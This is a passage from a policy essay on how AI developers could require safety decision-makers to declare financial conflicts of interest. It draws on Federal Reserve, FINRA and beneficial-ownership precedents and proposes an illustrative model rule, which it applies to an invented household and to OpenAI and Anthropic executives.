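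Spouses can reasonably object to disclosure, since they did not take the job and may not want their partner's employer to see their finances. An employer can limit the intrusion by asking only about relevant companies and recording the value in a broad band, and it need not make the spouse sell. The FOMC policy bans individual stocks but exempts shares that a spouse receives from an employer, so couples don't have to choose between two careers. AI companies could also let spouses keep such shares, but still require staff to declare them. Warsh's wife could keep her shares in Estée Lauder, where she is a director, but he named them in his agreement and promised to stay out of matters affecting the company.

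If a spouse refuses to answer, the declarant should report the refusal. The company can then decide whether the declarant should work on a particular decision. A refusal doesn't prove wrongdoing, since the spouse's employer may have required secrecy.

Nobody can compel an adult brother to list his investments for his sister's employer, and a rule that punished her for his silence would be unfair. For parents, siblings and adult children, declarants need only report the holdings they already know about. This leaves out holdings that nobody has mentioned to them, but those are the least likely to influence their decisions. Declarants can write "sibling" on the form without giving a name.

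### Who may read the declarations

If only the compliance office reads the declarations, staff and their relatives keep the most privacy, and a junior researcher may be more willing to disclose a job interview. But the office usually reports to managers who own shares, and it may lack the authority to question a founder. Sending executives' declarations to a board committee or a regulator reduces these problems, though the committee needs someone to summarise the declarations.

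Dividing the work among many reviewers can also make reviews inconsistent. In 2022 the Fed's central ethics staff did not have to review the reports of 25 of the 61 people under the trading policy, because each Reserve Bank reviewed its own. The Federal Reserve OIG found no standard procedure for keeping those reviews consistent. *Fed to address conflicts of interest for reserve bank officials* (Campbell, 2026) reports that three years later, in a related area, the inspector general found inconsistencies in how Reserve Banks reviewed prospective directors' stock holdings.

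Public declarations let outsiders check for conflicts of interest. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* compared federal judges' financial reports with court records and identified 131 judges who had heard 685 cases since 2010 involving companies in which they or their families owned shares. The law requires a judge to withdraw from such a case, however small the holding. Much of the information was already in the judges' own reports, but the courts had not reliably matched it to the judges' cases. Congress responded in 2022 with a law that requires faster reports of trades and a searchable online database. An AI company could miss conflicts in the same way if it collects staff declarations but does not compare them with its calendar of safety decisions.

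Publishing disclosures can harm the people they describe. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explains that the funder, which is close to AI safety, has generally stopped publishing staff members' relationships with grantees since August 2017. It also removed most of its old disclosures because some seemed to intrude unnecessarily on people's privacy. Publishing the wealth of ordinary staff would also help thieves choose their targets.

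Disclosure rules could also hurt recruitment, because a researcher who dislikes the form can join a competitor that has none and take their knowledge along. Warsh sold a fortune in assets to take the top job at the Fed, whose rules are far stricter than anything proposed here and forbid senior officials to buy individual stocks, but one man's choice about an exceptional post is weak evidence of how a 28-year-old biologist would react. The loss would probably be smallest if the large developers adopted similar rules and published declarations only for the few people who make the final decision.

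### Checking against brokers' records

For most of the time the Fed has collected these forms, it did not check them. Under federal ethics rules, reviewers take a report at "face value" unless something is plainly missing or they know from another source that it is wrong. In December 2021 a former governor added several unreported transactions to a report for 2020. In October 2022 a Reserve Bank president corrected five years of reports to include trades made during periods when trading was forbidden. The Federal Reserve OIG concluded that ethics officers would not have known of the governor's omissions if the governor had not reported them, and that they could have found both officials' omissions earlier with brokerage statements.

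One Fed official objected that collecting statements would take significant resources and might not be worthwhile. Another thought it excessive, because the Fed had no problem that made it necessary. The second objection is weak, since an office that never checks has little chance of finding a problem. The first is more serious, but the resources needed need not be large. If reviewing a household's statements took three hours, 100 households would take 300 hours, or seven and a half working weeks for one person. The New York Reserve Bank had already automated part of the work with software that compared brokers' records with the rules.

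The Fed relented and began requiring certain staff to submit transaction statements, according to ICBA's *Fed strengthens investing standards on senior officials* (2024), a notice from a bankers' trade group. Under the current policy, everyone in the senior group must submit their own statements and those of a spouse and dependent children. A sample of other staff with sensitive information must also submit statements. It is unclear how many omissions the statements have revealed, or whether they revealed Kugler's later trades.

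Employees who hand over their own account statements can leave out an account. Under FINRA's rule, brokerage employees need their employer's written consent to have an account at another brokerage, and must tell that brokerage where they work. The other brokerage must then send duplicate statements directly to the employer on written request. An AI company could get much the same result by asking staff and their spouses to authorise their brokers to send it copies.

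The method has limits even in the brokerage industry. The employer receives no statements for an account that the employee never mentions to either firm. Before consenting to an account at a bank or other institution outside FINRA, the employer has to consider whether it can get the records. FINRA confirms that the rule does not specify what an employer must look for in the statements. The greatest limit for AI companies is that shares in private companies often never pass through a broker.

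### Company records and ownership registers

A developer could ask its main suppliers to check a list of its safety staff against their own shareholders and consultants, which could reveal interests that the developer's share register does not show. There is a precedent in medicine, where drug and device makers must report their payments to US doctors and the government publishes the reports in a database called Open Payments. Researchers who compared the database with doctors' declarations in medical journals have repeatedly found payments missing from the declarations. Some of these omissions may be innocent, because the database contains errors and journals may ask only about payments related to the article. But researchers could find them only because the payers, who have less reason to hide the payments, had recorded them separately.

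No federal register in the United States will show an AI company who is behind a safety lead's Delaware company. The Corporate Transparency Act required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN, a bureau of the Treasury, which kept the reports confidential. In March 2025 an interim rule exempted US companies and US persons. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) announces that the exemption is now permanent and that FinCEN will delete what US persons had already reported. The Treasury's reason was the burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) gives 14 August 2026 as the date the final rule took effect. Foreign companies registered in the country must still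 report their foreign owners.

The European Union has kept its beneficial ownership registers, but its Court of Justice ended general public access to them in 2022. The registers had helped journalists and activists uncover conflicts of interest of a former Czech prime minister, according to Transparency International's *EU court ruling on beneficial ownership registers*. A year after the ruling, journalists and civil society groups in 13 of the 27 member states either could not see the information or often faced complex requirements.

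Under a newer EU directive, the sixth on money laundering, a reader needs a "legitimate interest". Transparency International's *Countdown to new EU beneficial ownership rules* explains that the directive presumes one for journalists, civil society and academics whose work is connected to money laundering, and gave states until July 2026 to finish adopting the rules. States must also have ways of keeping the data accurate and up to date, as Transparency International EU's *EU legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) notes. National practice still varies:

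- Italy limits private readers to those with a "relevant and differentiated legal interest", according to A&O Shearman's *Operation of the register of beneficial owners*.
- Estonia has restricted access since 10 July 2026 to people whom its finance ministry authorises, as e-Business Register's *Change in access to beneficial ownership data from 10 July 2026* announces.

The court has widened access in one respect. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anti-money laundering* (2026) reports a judgment of 21 May that people with a legitimate interest can learn who benefits from Italian trust mandates, in which a trustee manages property for someone else. Arrangements of this kind hide an owner best. An employer that only wants to check a form would probably struggle to show a legitimate interest, but it could ask a declarant with a European company to supply the register entry.

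### Random audits, penalties and colleagues' reports

An in-depth audit, with tax returns, fund statements and grant letters, is too expensive and intrusive to repeat for everyone each year. Random selection spreads the burden and avoids singling out people who have honestly declared a lot. If the office audits 10% of declarants a year, someone who conceals an interest for four years has a probability of

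1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 34%

of being chosen at least once. At 25% a year, the probability is 68%. Selection does not guarantee discovery, since the auditor may not see the right document.

Random audits also let a company estimate how many holdings are undeclared, which it cannot do from declarations alone. Suppose the company whose 100 safety staff declared 18 relevant holdings by spouses picks 25 of the staff at random, audits them, and finds six such holdings, four of them declared. If about two-thirds of all such holdings were declared, the total is 18 / (2/3) = 27, so roughly nine are undeclared. This estimate is rough, since one more undeclared holding in the sample would raise the total to more than 31.

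Penalties should distinguish mistakes from concealment. If correcting a form brings the same penalty as being caught, people have little reason to correct one. In 2024 Kugler corrected her record, the couple sold the shares, and officials found her in compliance. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* similarly promises not to punish over-disclosure. The company should also specify who decides the penalties. Several Fed officials did not know who was responsible for deciding the consequences of a violation at a Reserve Bank, and one described the process as largely ad hoc.

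Some interests, such as a promise between friends, leave no record that an auditor could ask for, but a colleague may hear of them in conversation. Companies need to protect people who report them in good faith, especially when the report concerns a senior person. They should also expect some reports to be mistaken or malicious, and let the declarant reply before anyone else learns of the accusation.

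### A model rule, for illustration

The following rule combines these choices. It is an illustration, and no company or regulator has adopted it.

1. The rule covers everyone who in the past 12 months chose or ran a test for a safety decision, wrote the recommendation, took part in the decision or could have overruled it. It also covers the directors and trustees who supervise them.
2. Declarants report interests in the employer and in each company on the compliance office's list of competitors, suppliers, large customers, evaluators and companies in which the employer invests. Interests include shares, options, unvested stock, loans secured by shares, contracts tied to a share price, board seats and job talks.
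3. They include the interests of a spouse or partner, whom they must ask once a year, and of dependent children. For parents, siblings and adult children, they report what they already know.
4. If the household controls a company, trust or family office, they list everything it owns. For any other private fund or trust, they name it and its manager, report the relevant holdings they know of, and let the office ask the manager about the rest. They omit diversified public funds.
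5. They list separately any shares that they can vote or advise on without gaining from them.
6. They may omit a listed company other than the employer if the household's total interest in it is below $10,000.
7. They declare on taking the role, once a year and within 30 days of a change, and confirm the declaration before each safety decision. It covers the past 12 months and names the recipient of any gift or private sale. An asset that they expect to get back still counts as theirs.
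8. A compliance office that does not report to the people who make the safety decision reads everything. The decision-makers receive a one-page summary, and the board receives executives' declarations in full. The company publishes the declarations of those with the final say, without relatives' names, and only totals for everyone else.
9. Brokers send the office statements for the household's accounts. The office audits a random quarter of declarants each year.
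10. A prompt correction carries no penalty. Concealment can cost a person their role in safety decisions. The company protects colleagues who report omissions in good faith, and does not use declarations to enforce its limits on share transfers.

### The invented household under the model rule

The safety lead with five indirect holdings could previously complete an individual declaration with only the name of a friend's fund. Under the model rule the entries would be:

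| Holding | Entry on the form | Record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse's options | $400,000 in the cloud supplier | The grant letter |
| Brother's stake | 12% of a rival, if the lead knows of it | His public ownership report |
| Child's trust | $50,000 in the chip maker | The bank's yearly statement |
| Friend's fund | The fund and its manager, plus $30,000 in the data-centre builder if the lead knows or the manager answers | The manager's reply |
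| Donor-advised fund | $2.5 million of employer shares, listed as influence without gain | The charity's account statement |

The form now covers all five, although two of the entries depend on what someone else has told the lead or the office. Ordinary brokerage statements would probably confirm none of them, so the check that suits Fed officials, who mostly deal in listed securities, would work poorly for this household. The office would rely instead on audits and on documents from other people.

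The rule also produces five entries of very different importance. The one-page summary should list the spouse's options first for a decision that affects the cloud supplier, and note that the brother's stake might make the lead favour a delay.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's documented interests

| Interest | Result under the model rule |
|---|---|
| Altman's direct stakes in Helion and Cerebras | Declared once each company is on the list |
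| The Altman family's stake in Stoke Space, through Hydrazine | Declared from the start, because the family controls Hydrazine |
| Altman's interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator | Declared, though its value is uncertain |
| Altman's seat on the board of Merge Labs | Declared once OpenAI invests in the company |
| Brockman's share of Altman's family office | Declared by name; the office can find the contents in Altman's declaration |
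| Daniela Amodei's shares, for Holden Karnofsky | Declared as a spouse's interest |
| Dario Amodei's votes over charities' shares | Declared as influence without gain |
| Narasimhan's shares through Bodhi | Declared, because he controls Bodhi |
| A trustee's talks about a job at Anthropic | Declared, and Anthropic knows of them already |

The rule works least well for Helion. Altman first proposed working with it in late 2022, when the compliance office would have had no reason to put a fusion company on its list. His stake would have appeared on his form only afterwards, but his colleagues needed to know about it at the meeting where he made the proposal. Requiring executives to declare every private company they hold a stake in would fix this, but Altman has invested in hundreds, and his form would become as hard to read as Warsh's. A simpler remedy is to require anyone who proposes a deal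 to declare their interest in the other company at the same time. This requirement belongs in the ordinary policy on purchases and investments, which could use the same declarations.

For Karnofsky, the rule would produce an accurate entry that told his colleagues nothing new. It would not cover Altman's request that SoftBank invest in Helion, Brockman's gratitude to Altman, or the household that Karnofsky shared with two OpenAI researchers in 2017. A company could ask about close friends and housemates, and the grant-maker's policy already includes a question about friends. Staff would then have to judge which friendships are close enough to report, and some would understandably decide that their employer should not be asking.
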